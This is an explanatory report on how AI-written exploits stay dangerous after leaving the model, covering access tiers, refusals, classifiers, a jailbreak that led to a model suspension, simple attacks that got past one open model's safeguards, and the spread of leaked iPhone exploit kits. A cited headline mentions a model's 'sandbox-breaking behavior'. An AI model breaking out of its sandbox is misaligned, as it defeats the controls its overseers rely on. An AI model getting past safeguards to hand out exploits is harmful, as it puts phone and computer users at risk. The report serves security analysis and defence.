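# Controlling AI-written exploit code after it leaves the model

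## Why an exploit stays dangerous without the model that wrote it

An exploit is computer code that uses a flaw in software to gain access, control or data. Security researchers write exploits to show that a flaw matters, while criminals and intelligence services write them to break in. Until recently, writing one required a specialist. In 2026 AI models began to do it on request, and some AI developers responded by limiting who could use their strongest models. That April, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

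Restricting access to a model does not stop people from using exploits it has already written. An exploit is a file, often a small one, and it runs without an account or any connection to the company that trained the model. If Anthropic closed a partner's account, every exploit the partner had saved would still work. A standalone artifact is a model output that, like these exploits, works without further access to the model.

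Access controls limit who may use a model and for which requests, while output-level measures apply to the exploit code, or to knowledge of it, after the model has produced it.

### The basic terms, on one phone

Suppose that a phone's owner has put off an update for three weeks. The old version of the phone's web browser contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. (The US standards agency NIST uses the word more widely, for weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well.)

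A researcher who finds the flaw might first build a web page that makes the browser crash. That page is a proof of concept (PoC), code that shows the vulnerability is real, whether or not it is reliable enough for an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it. A page that quietly copied the owner's messages would be an exploit. An exploit's reliability matters because an attacker may get only one try. Security professionals use the terms loosely and often call a fully working exploit a "PoC", so the label is a poor guide to how dangerous a file is.

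An exploit kit packages several exploits with the software that selects and delivers them. Coruna, a kit for iPhones, selected an exploit that suited the phone when its owner visited a page carrying the kit. It is documented to have spread well beyond its first users.

While the browser's maker has no fix, the vulnerability is a zero-day. Definitions of this term vary. NIST's entry for *zero day attack* depends on whether the vulnerability was previously unknown. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists three meanings each for zero-day vulnerability, zero-day exploit and zero-day attack. Some depend on what the maker knows, some on what the public knows, and some on whether a fix exists. Whether a fix exists is the useful test for the phone's owner, who has no update to install until then.

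Then the maker releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. The vulnerability is now an N-day, meaning it is publicly known or patched but still present on every phone that has not been updated. (TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* entry applies the new name earlier, when the flaw becomes public.) The time between a patch's release and its installation is the patch gap, which is three weeks so far for this phone. The phone is no safer than before the release, and it may be less safe, because attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw.

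### What Mythos Preview produced in April 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the main record. Anthropic published it on 7 April, the day it announced the model. Its most quoted result involves flaws that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the browser Firefox. Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed them in Firefox 148. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 about 350 chances to turn those flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice. When Anthropic reran the experiment as a benchmark, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

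According to the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, the model had five trials with each of 50 categories of crash. To get a full score, its exploit had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary code on a web page cannot do. The model's 181 successes in 250 trials are a rate of about 72%.

The test behind that number ran on a stand-in for one part of Firefox, without the sandbox (the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer) or several other defences, so none of the 181 files would have been enough to take over a Firefox user's machine. Nearly all of the 181 successful attempts also relied on the same two bugs, so two fixes from Mozilla were enough to make almost all of the files useless against an updated browser. When Anthropic removed those two bugs from the test, the rate of full success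 fell to 4.4%, according to the web page *Firefox 147*, which converts the card's charts into numbers. Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Other tests used real software with its defences switched on. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old vulnerability in the operating system FreeBSD and, after several hours with no human help beyond the first request, produced an exploit that gives complete control of a server from anywhere on the internet. Across roughly a thousand open-source projects, it took full control of ten fully patched targets, while its two predecessors never got past the third step of a five-step severity scale. It also wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to make some of the browser exploits more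 severe.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to break into a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, not a measured rate, but it means more people might end up with such a file on their computer, and some of them will have had no practice in keeping one secure.

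The model also failed to exploit some of the flaws it found. After several thousand scans of Linux, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it had exploited none of them over a network. It found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to isolate customers from one another, but could not build a working exploit from it. Outside testers reported that it found no novel exploit against a properly configured and patched sandbox.

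More than 99% of the vulnerabilities still had no patch in April, so Anthropic withheld the details. Live Science's *Claude Mythos explained* noted that this made the company's account difficult to check independently. Better evidence arrived within weeks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the security company Bugcrowd built a test called ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in the Chrome engine that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview got its own code to run in 21 cases, and no other model managed one on the same set-up. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within a two-hour limit and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both tests, but outside academics designed the tests, and the ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts.

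*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's clear advance was in writing exploits. On tests that mostly measure this skill, it puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library, the model found one low-severity vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it beat earlier tools.

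The April figures are now a lower bound. Anthropic rated Mythos 5, from June, as modestly better at exploit work and found that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the version current since November.

### One file, from generation to the long tail

A tester with approved access might ask a model for an exploit against the browser on the neglected phone. The company that runs the model can control access before this request by refusing the tester an account, or during it by filtering what the tester asks for. Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that spot cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. A watermark, a hidden mark in generated code that lets someone recognise its source later, also has to go in while the model is writing the file.

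Once a tester saves an exploit, controls on access to the model can stop the tester from making another, but they don't restrict use of the one already saved. The file may be on a test machine, in a bug report and in a backup. Anthropic itself held such files in April, when it published hash commitments (fingerprints of secret documents, which later prove that the documents existed unchanged) for two browser exploit chains and a way past a smartphone's lock screen, among others. Handling rules for stored files set who may open them, on which machines, and when someone must delete them.

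People then share the exploit, often for good reasons. The browser's maker needs enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and Anthropic has outside contractors check serious reports before it sends them on. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the details on an agreed or announced date. Until then, everyone who knows the details observes an embargo. So even when everyone behaves well, several organisations may soon hold the exploit or a description detailed enough to rebuild it from.

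An exploit can spread beyond that circle through theft, sale, careless upload or deliberate publication. Trade bans address the sale, and takedowns address publicly posted copies but not those people have already downloaded. The code to be copied can be very short. Researchers at the security company Theori found the Linux flaw Copy Fail in 2026 with AI assistance, in about an hour of scanning according to SC Media's *'Copy Fail' bug can obtain root privileges in Linux distributions since 2017*. The public exploit is 732 bytes long (University of Toronto, *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape*), about the length of a paragraph, and gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

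Someone then uses the file to attack the phone. Security tools may detect the attack, and an investigator who recovers the code can begin attribution, which means establishing which person, group or model made, leaked or used it. A watermark added at the start would become useful only at this point, perhaps months later, and only if it had survived.

The maker may release a patch before or after any of this use. The file then stops working on each phone whose owner installs the patch. One of the goals CERT/CC lists for vulnerability response is to "reduce the population of vulnerable product instances as quickly as possible", and patching is the only measure in the sequence that does this directly.

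The number of vulnerable devices rarely falls to zero. CERT/CC uses the term "forever day" for a vulnerability that nobody expects to be patched, and describes three ways this can happen: the maker has stopped supporting the product, the maker no longer exists, or the operator never installs the fix. Old phones easily fall into the first group. Waiting for an update doesn't protect their owners, and the exploit may keep working until they throw the phone away.

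### Who has it, what it still opens, and who could remake it

How dangerous an exploit file is at any given time depends on who holds a copy, how many systems remain vulnerable, and how easily someone else could make the same exploit. Handling rules and takedowns are meant to limit who holds a copy, while patches reduce the number of vulnerable systems. Delaying the release of details is mostly meant to keep the exploit hard to recreate while the patches go out.

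A patch cuts the number of vulnerable systems, but Carlini and colleagues call it "a roadmap to the bug", and AI has made it much quicker to work back from the patch to the bug. Keeping one copy of an exploit secret also protects less when a stranger can produce an equivalent. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models of Mythos Preview's level to become widely available in six to twelve months. By Anthropic's own reckoning, it took about four. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build complete exploits without human help. The model is open-weight, so anyone may download it and run it on their own hardware. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the comparison, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that open models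 are catching up. It measured GLM-5.3's predecessor at four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for the open models of 2025.

A leaked exploit differs from a leaked model in more than size. Whoever has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can keep producing new exploits, but running the model takes serious hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. At one byte each, they would take up about a billion times the space of the Copy Fail script, which fits in an email.

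An exploit works on a limited set of targets because it depends on one flaw, or a short chain of them, and often on the target's exact build. Carlini and colleagues expected that recompiling Linux with different settings would break the two exploits they described in most detail. Some exploits depend much less on the build. The Copy Fail script worked on essentially every Linux distribution shipped since 2017, but it stops working on each machine that gets the fix. Stolen model weights remain useful after a fix because whoever holds them can use the model to exploit another flaw.

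## Access controls on the model and the point where they stop

AI developers have controlled access in 2026 by choosing which organisations get a model, checking the identity of individual users, blocking particular requests, closing accounts and removing attack material from training data. Anthropic began with the strictest arrangement, a list of organisations it had picked, and had replaced it with a much more open one by October.

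### Project Glasswing's members

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners were to look for weaknesses in their own most important systems and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work and did not plan to make the model generally available.

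In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing. They came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attacker compromising their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model.

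In April, during the list's first month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm who the users were or what they had made with the model, so it isn't publicly known whether they produced an exploit. If Bloomberg was right, the weak point was a vendor, and choosing partners carefully does little to prevent that.

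### From chosen partners to verified users

Too many people defend software for a living for Anthropic to select them one organisation at a time. In June the company thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

OpenAI had already moved towards checking identities. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* described a programme for users of GPT-5.3-Codex, with more permissive models available by invitation. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant more willing to help vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI wrote that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

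OpenAI and Anthropic now sort approved users into tiers. OpenAI announced two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026), and Anthropic followed with three on 6 October (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Work it is for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
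| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users each |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
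| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing | Individuals and organisations |

All three of Anthropic's access tiers include Mythos 5.2, whose predecessor was available to only about 50 organisations in April. An independent bug hunter with an ordinary paid plan can apply for the Defense Access tier by showing a government photo ID and perhaps taking a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The bug hunter's use of the model is still restricted, since exploit development falls under the Red Team tier.

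That tier has stricter requirements. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability or with a recognised accreditation. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and limits outbound network traffic. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members into this tier.

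OpenAI is more open to individuals at its highest access tier, Daybreak Red, which an approved researcher working alone can get. Since September, every individual account in the programme has needed a hardware security key. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A researcher who passes an identity check can later become careless, change employer or lose a laptop.

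### One model with two sets of safeguards

Most users never apply to any of these programmes. They encounter refusals, which the developer trains into the model, and classifiers, which run outside the model and screen requests.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that its two current models are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is on general sale because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 is for people who have passed a verification programme. When Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications send it to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The general public therefore already uses a model with Mythos-level ability, and depends on the safeguards to prevent its misuse.

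According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, verification allows Anthropic to lift its block on work that attackers and defenders both do, including exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't lift the block on work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

OpenAI tested its safeguards by measuring how often its models complied with requests for exploit chains, ways around login checks and similar material. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of the requests with all safeguards on. Daybreak Blue removes the outer screening, but the rate rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

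The test measures the model's willingness to comply and provides little evidence about whether the resulting code works. Still, trained refusals evidently accounted for nearly all the blocking of these requests, and very little of that blocking remains for users OpenAI has admitted to Daybreak Red. For those users, the company relies on admitting the right people and monitoring what they do.

Safeguards on a public model can also fail. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to put Mythos-level cyber abilities on general sale, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The US government then used export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned of a jailbreak,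 a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

Both models were returning by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique. The cases it misses matter more for exploits than for most kinds of misuse, because a user who gets through once may obtain a file they can use without making a second request.

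### Monitoring and bans

Once a user is inside, the developer can watch the account. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so that automated systems can look for misuse. In the verification programme, people also review what those systems flag. Organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for now, which leaves Anthropic with less to look back at if something goes wrong. (Retained logs may also help an investigator trace an exploit later.)

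Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A company that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses its special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak accounts and requires users to make legal attestations about their work.

Monitoring may detect misuse too late. Developing an exploit to test a client's security can look identical to developing one for an illegal intrusion into a computer system for quite a while, and the evidence that distinguishes them may come from what the user does next. By then the user may have saved working code.

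### Taking attack material out of the training data

Refusals, classifiers and bans depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's accounts or filters, and can retrain it to refuse less. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might still limit what the model can do, at least until someone trains it on that material.

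The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the new model's gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

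That reduction is real but small, and Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests why. The company attributes the model's cyber abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove from a product it sells to programmers. Anthropic has tried something similar with Opus 4.7, saying it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities, according to a headline on ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*.

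### What restricted access buys

The best argument for access controls is that if a model never writes an exploit, nobody has to store it safely, trace it or rush out a patch for it. No output-level measure has this advantage.

There is some evidence that the controls prevent exploits. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI's open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison too, and serious attackers will try more than simple techniques. But OpenAI's 1.5% figure also suggests that a hosted model with good safeguards refuses most of the people who ask it for an exploit.

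Access controls also give defenders time to patch. About twenty weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. By early June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

The number of flaws found overstates how much the head start helped, because a vulnerability that a partner has found but nobody has fixed can still be exploited by the next capable model. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching what the models found. In August it set aside $35 million in usage credits to help open-source projects, with patching live vulnerabilities as one of three priorities, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. That same month, OpenAI was still working to disclose more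 than 400 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6-Cyber had helped it find in a single operating-system kernel. To judge the head start properly, one would need to know how many fixes had reached users by late August.

### Who gets the head start

The time also went first to the organisations Anthropic had chosen. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie accepted that it was sensible to start with the largest software makers, but they worried about everybody else. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They help less with industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software when the people using them don't know those fields. An attacker who does know one of those fields could still use the model's reasoning effectively.

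Schneier and Lie wanted structured access for academics and specialists, independent audits, and published performance figures. They also objected on principle to a private company making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure gets defended first. Axios wrote in June that AI companies now help decide which security firms can compete using the best tools.

Anthropic has since addressed part of this criticism. The June expansion added the water, power and healthcare sectors, and the October tiers let individual researchers apply. The company still decides who gets access, with the US government now involved at the highest tier.

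One reader of the essay replied that wider access creates more chances of abuse. It also creates more copies of exploit code. Access grew from fifty organisations to about two hundred, and a single organisation in the Red Team tier can give up to 75 people a model that will develop exploits for them. Defenders need this for their work, but as a developer gives more of them access, more exploit files end up outside its control.

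### Files that approved users already hold

Even the June suspension, about as complete as an access control can be, could not affect exploits that users had already saved.

Anthropic's programme rules place some limits on what happens to output after it leaves the model. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for customers. If its staff run the model on a customer's behalf, the customer may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed, not the raw output. The two higher tiers also require company-controlled devices and limits on outbound traffic, which may make it harder for a file to leave by accident.

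These precautions are useful, but the penalty for serving customers without approval is removal from the programme, and a removed firm still has its saved files.

### When other models catch up

Attackers need only one comparable model, if they can download it, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

Zhipu briefly restricted access to its model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. It also added systems to screen risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented the release as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.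 Schneier and Lie make a similar complaint, but releasing the weights is a much more drastic remedy than theirs.

Then Zhipu published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic still require. According to AISI, once weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model, watch for misuse or withdraw it.

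How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview depends on the test, but the GLM models improved quickly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the previous version at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's much weaker predecessor, on cyber tasks in June. In Anthropic's September comparison, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, with 50 exploits in 410 attempts to Mythos Preview's 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

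Other measurements rate GLM-5.3 lower. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security research firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

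The leading models have also improved. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Restricting Mythos 5.2 therefore probably still keeps some exploits out of attackers' reach until open models catch up. Restricting a model at the level of April's Mythos Preview now achieves much less, because attackers can download one that is nearly as capable.

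No visible wave of attacks has followed so far. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. This is only partly reassuring, because an exploit doesn't usually show which model wrote it, and people running GLM-5.3 on their own machines leave no logs with Zhipu.

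## How leaked exploit kits have spread

There is almost no public record yet of an AI-written exploit passing from one attacker to another. But governments and surveillance companies have been losing control of their human-written exploits for more than a decade.

In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of internal files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included exploits for flaws in Flash Player that its maker, Adobe, did not know about. Within days, criminals had one of the exploits working in their own exploit kits.

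In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that most researchers trace to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a patch a month before. On 12 May, two months after the patch, the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine and reached more than 200,000 unpatched computers. NotPetya, a destructive program that posed as ransomware, used the exploit again on 27 June. The US and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia. If they were right, two adversaries of the United States used the exploit within eleven weeks of its release.

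Those leaks were sudden and public. Coruna and DarkSword, the two iPhone kits that became publicly known in March 2026, had already been passing between users for months, and researchers have tracked them in much more detail.

### Coruna's three known users

The fullest account of the first kit is *Coruna* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups. The Coruna kit held 23 exploits in five chains. A chain is a series of exploits that together take an attacker from a web page to control of the whole phone. The five chains covered iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). The most advanced exploits used techniques that were not public. The exploits also came with extensive documentation in what Google calls native English, which lets someone who didn't write the code use it and change it.

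Google first caught part of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it in highly targeted operations. Google has named neither the company nor the customer. The exploit it recovered used a flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier, on 22 January 2024. According to Google's list of the kit's contents, Apple had by that date fixed all five browser flaws that Coruna used to get into a phone. So when Google first found it, Coruna was already a kit for phones that had not been updated for more than a year.

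In the summer of 2025 the same software turned up in Ukraine. Someone had hidden it in the pages of many local websites, including online shops and sellers of industrial equipment. Security researchers call this a watering-hole attack: the attacker tampers with a site that the intended victims already visit. Only selected iPhones in one area received the exploits. Google attributes the campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group that it tracks as UNC6353. (Google gives UNC numbers to clusters of activity that it hasn't tied to a known group.)

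The third group to use Coruna was after money. Google calls it UNC6691 and says it operates from China. At the end of 2025, Google found the kit on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, that urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. Anyone who did received the exploits, regardless of location. At least once, the group put the developers' debug version online, with every exploit readable and labelled with its internal code name. Google learned the kit's name from this version and eventually collected a few hundred samples covering all five exploit chains.

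A payload is the software an attacker runs on a device after exploits have compromised it. UNC6691's payload looked for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, and it had modules for 18 wallet apps. Google says it wouldn't expect this from a surveillance vendor. The payload's log messages were in Chinese while the exploits' comments were in English, which makes it easy to tell the later addition from the original product.

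Nobody has publicly explained how the kit passed from one user to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group infers "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". The phone-security company iVerify had been investigating the kit independently. Its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) describes a government tool that was leaked or stolen and then resold, though the kit's origin is in dispute. Insiders do sell exploits; Peter Williams, an executive at a US defence contractor, went to prison for selling them to a Russian buyer.

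UNC6691, the Chinese group, probably got its debug version from somebody who had the kit in a more original form. The group could in principle have copied the exploits from an infected Ukrainian website without buying anything, but an ordinary visitor to those sites would have received scrambled code without the developers' labels.

### How many phones Coruna reached

Aviatrix, a network-security vendor, puts the number of affected devices at 42,000 or more. The figure comes from iVerify, which estimated it from the volume of traffic to the criminal campaign's control server. This method can count some phones twice and miss others. The estimate also excludes the surveillance customer's targets and the Ukrainian victims, although both of those campaigns were selective and probably much smaller.

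Forty-two thousand is a small fraction of the world's iPhones but a large number for an iPhone exploit. According to SecurityWeek, iVerify called the Coruna attacks the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iOS. iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole described Coruna as the "EternalBlue moment" of mobile security, iVerify reports.

Coruna is comparable to WannaCry in how the exploits passed from a state's arsenal to criminals, through a leak or sale, but not in scale. WannaCry spread between computers by itself and hit about five times as many machines in a few days, while Coruna could infect a device only when someone opened a web page.

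### DarkSword before the leak

Two weeks after its work on Coruna, iVerify found another kit, on servers linked to the same suspected Russian group. Google already knew about the kit and had reported the flaws it exploited to Apple in late 2025. Google, iVerify and Lookout published their findings together on 18 March 2026.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a narrower, more current product than Coruna. DarkSword used six vulnerabilities and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Attackers had used three of the six as zero-days. Apple fixed the flaws in stages, the last of them in iOS 26.3.

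Google had seen these users before the kit became public:

| First seen | User | Targets | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | UNC6748, an unidentified group | People in Saudi Arabia, through a fake Snapchat site | GHOSTKNIFE |
| Late November 2025 | PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor | People in Turkey, and in January 2026 people in Malaysia, for a different customer | GHOSTSABER |
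| December 2025 | UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | Visitors to Ukrainian websites | GHOSTBLADE |

Google thought other vendors or groups probably had the kit too. Cole told CyberScoop that entirely separate people had made DarkSword and Coruna. If so, UNC6353 had obtained advanced iPhone exploits from two makers within about half a year.

The three users had different versions of the kit. UNC6748's copy gained support for newer phones twice during November, but one of the additions did not account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google suspects that someone wrote that addition months before UNC6748 acquired or used it. UNC6353 started later, and its copy supported fewer versions of iOS but picked the right exploit for each phone, which UNC6748's failed to do. Google suggests that either the later users corrected the mistakes themselves,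 or UNC6748 got its updates first and the developers fixed the bugs afterwards. Either way, the kit was still changing after it had reached several customers.

UNC6353 doesn't seem to have fully understood the code it was using. A Russian comment in the code suggests that the group did not know whether the later stages needed a particular setting, and left it in to be safe. Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) reports that nobody had tried to disguise the code and that it was full of comments and log messages. Lookout calls the group well funded and well connected "but technically less sophisticated". The websites the group had tampered with included those of an independent news agency covering the Donbas and a Ukrainian appeals court.

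UNC6353 used GHOSTBLADE to collect messages, passwords, photos and location history from phones, all useful for espionage. Lookout found that it also targeted many cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets. It finished within minutes and then deleted its own files. Lookout concluded that UNC6353 wanted money as well as intelligence, but said the financial motive might have been an earlier owner's. The features of a tool that has had several owners are weak evidence of its current user's aims.

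iVerify also ran an experiment that bears directly on whether such files need their maker. Its researchers took the exploit modules they had captured, set up a server of their own and iVerify "successfully achieved device infection". They had no account with a seller and no help from the developers.

### The copy on GitHub

Within days of the March announcement, somebody posted a newer version of DarkSword on GitHub, the code-sharing site, as TechCrunch first reported. The files differed slightly from those iVerify had analysed but pointed to the same servers, according to 9to5Mac.

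Greg Lesnewich of the email-security company Proofpoint told The Hacker News (2026) that the uploader's copy came directly from one of UNC6353's infected websites. By his account, the espionage group had put working, undisguised code on public web pages, and someone saved it without needing an insider or a break-in at the developer's offices.

Kits that work through the browser are generally vulnerable in this way because the attacker has to send the exploit to the victim's device, which may belong to a researcher. PARS Defense had encrypted its exploits on the way to the phone, which makes them harder to copy, but this did not protect the version that a less careful user was distributing in Ukraine.

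iVerify's other co-founder, Matthias Frielingsdorf, was blunt about how little skill the leaked version demanded. The files were ordinary HTML and JavaScript, the languages of web pages, and by his account they would "work out of the box" with no knowledge of iOS. "I don't think that can be contained anymore," he said, as quoted in TechRepublic's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack*. A Google spokesperson agreed with his assessment, AppleInsider reports. iVerify sells protection against exactly this sort of attack, so the agreement from Google is useful, and so is what happened over the following months.

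The leak also helped defenders. In *Three lessons from DarkSword*, Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) called it "a rare opportunity" to study the full source code of a professional exploit kit, which almost nobody outside governments and spyware vendors gets to see. They work for Jamf, which manages Apple devices for businesses.

CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reported that up to a quarter of all iPhones still ran some version of iOS 18, and that hundreds of millions could be vulnerable. A quarter is an upper limit on the share that was vulnerable, because it includes phones on iOS 18.7.3 or later, which Lookout lists as safe, and phones on versions older than 18.4, which DarkSword did not support.

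### Who used the leaked kit

The first known user was another arm of Russian intelligence. On 26 March, eight days after the public announcement, a group that Proofpoint calls TA446 sent emails disguised as invitations from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Other researchers call the group Star Blizzard and link it to the Russian security service FSB. The recipients included Leonid Volkov, a prominent Russian opposition politician. Proofpoint had not seen the group target Apple devices before, and attributed the new ability to the leak.

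Star Blizzard also chose its targets less selectively than usual, going after government bodies, universities, banks, law firms and think tanks. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian APT Star Blizzard Adopts DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit*, Proofpoint took this as a sign that the group was trying its new tool on whoever it could.

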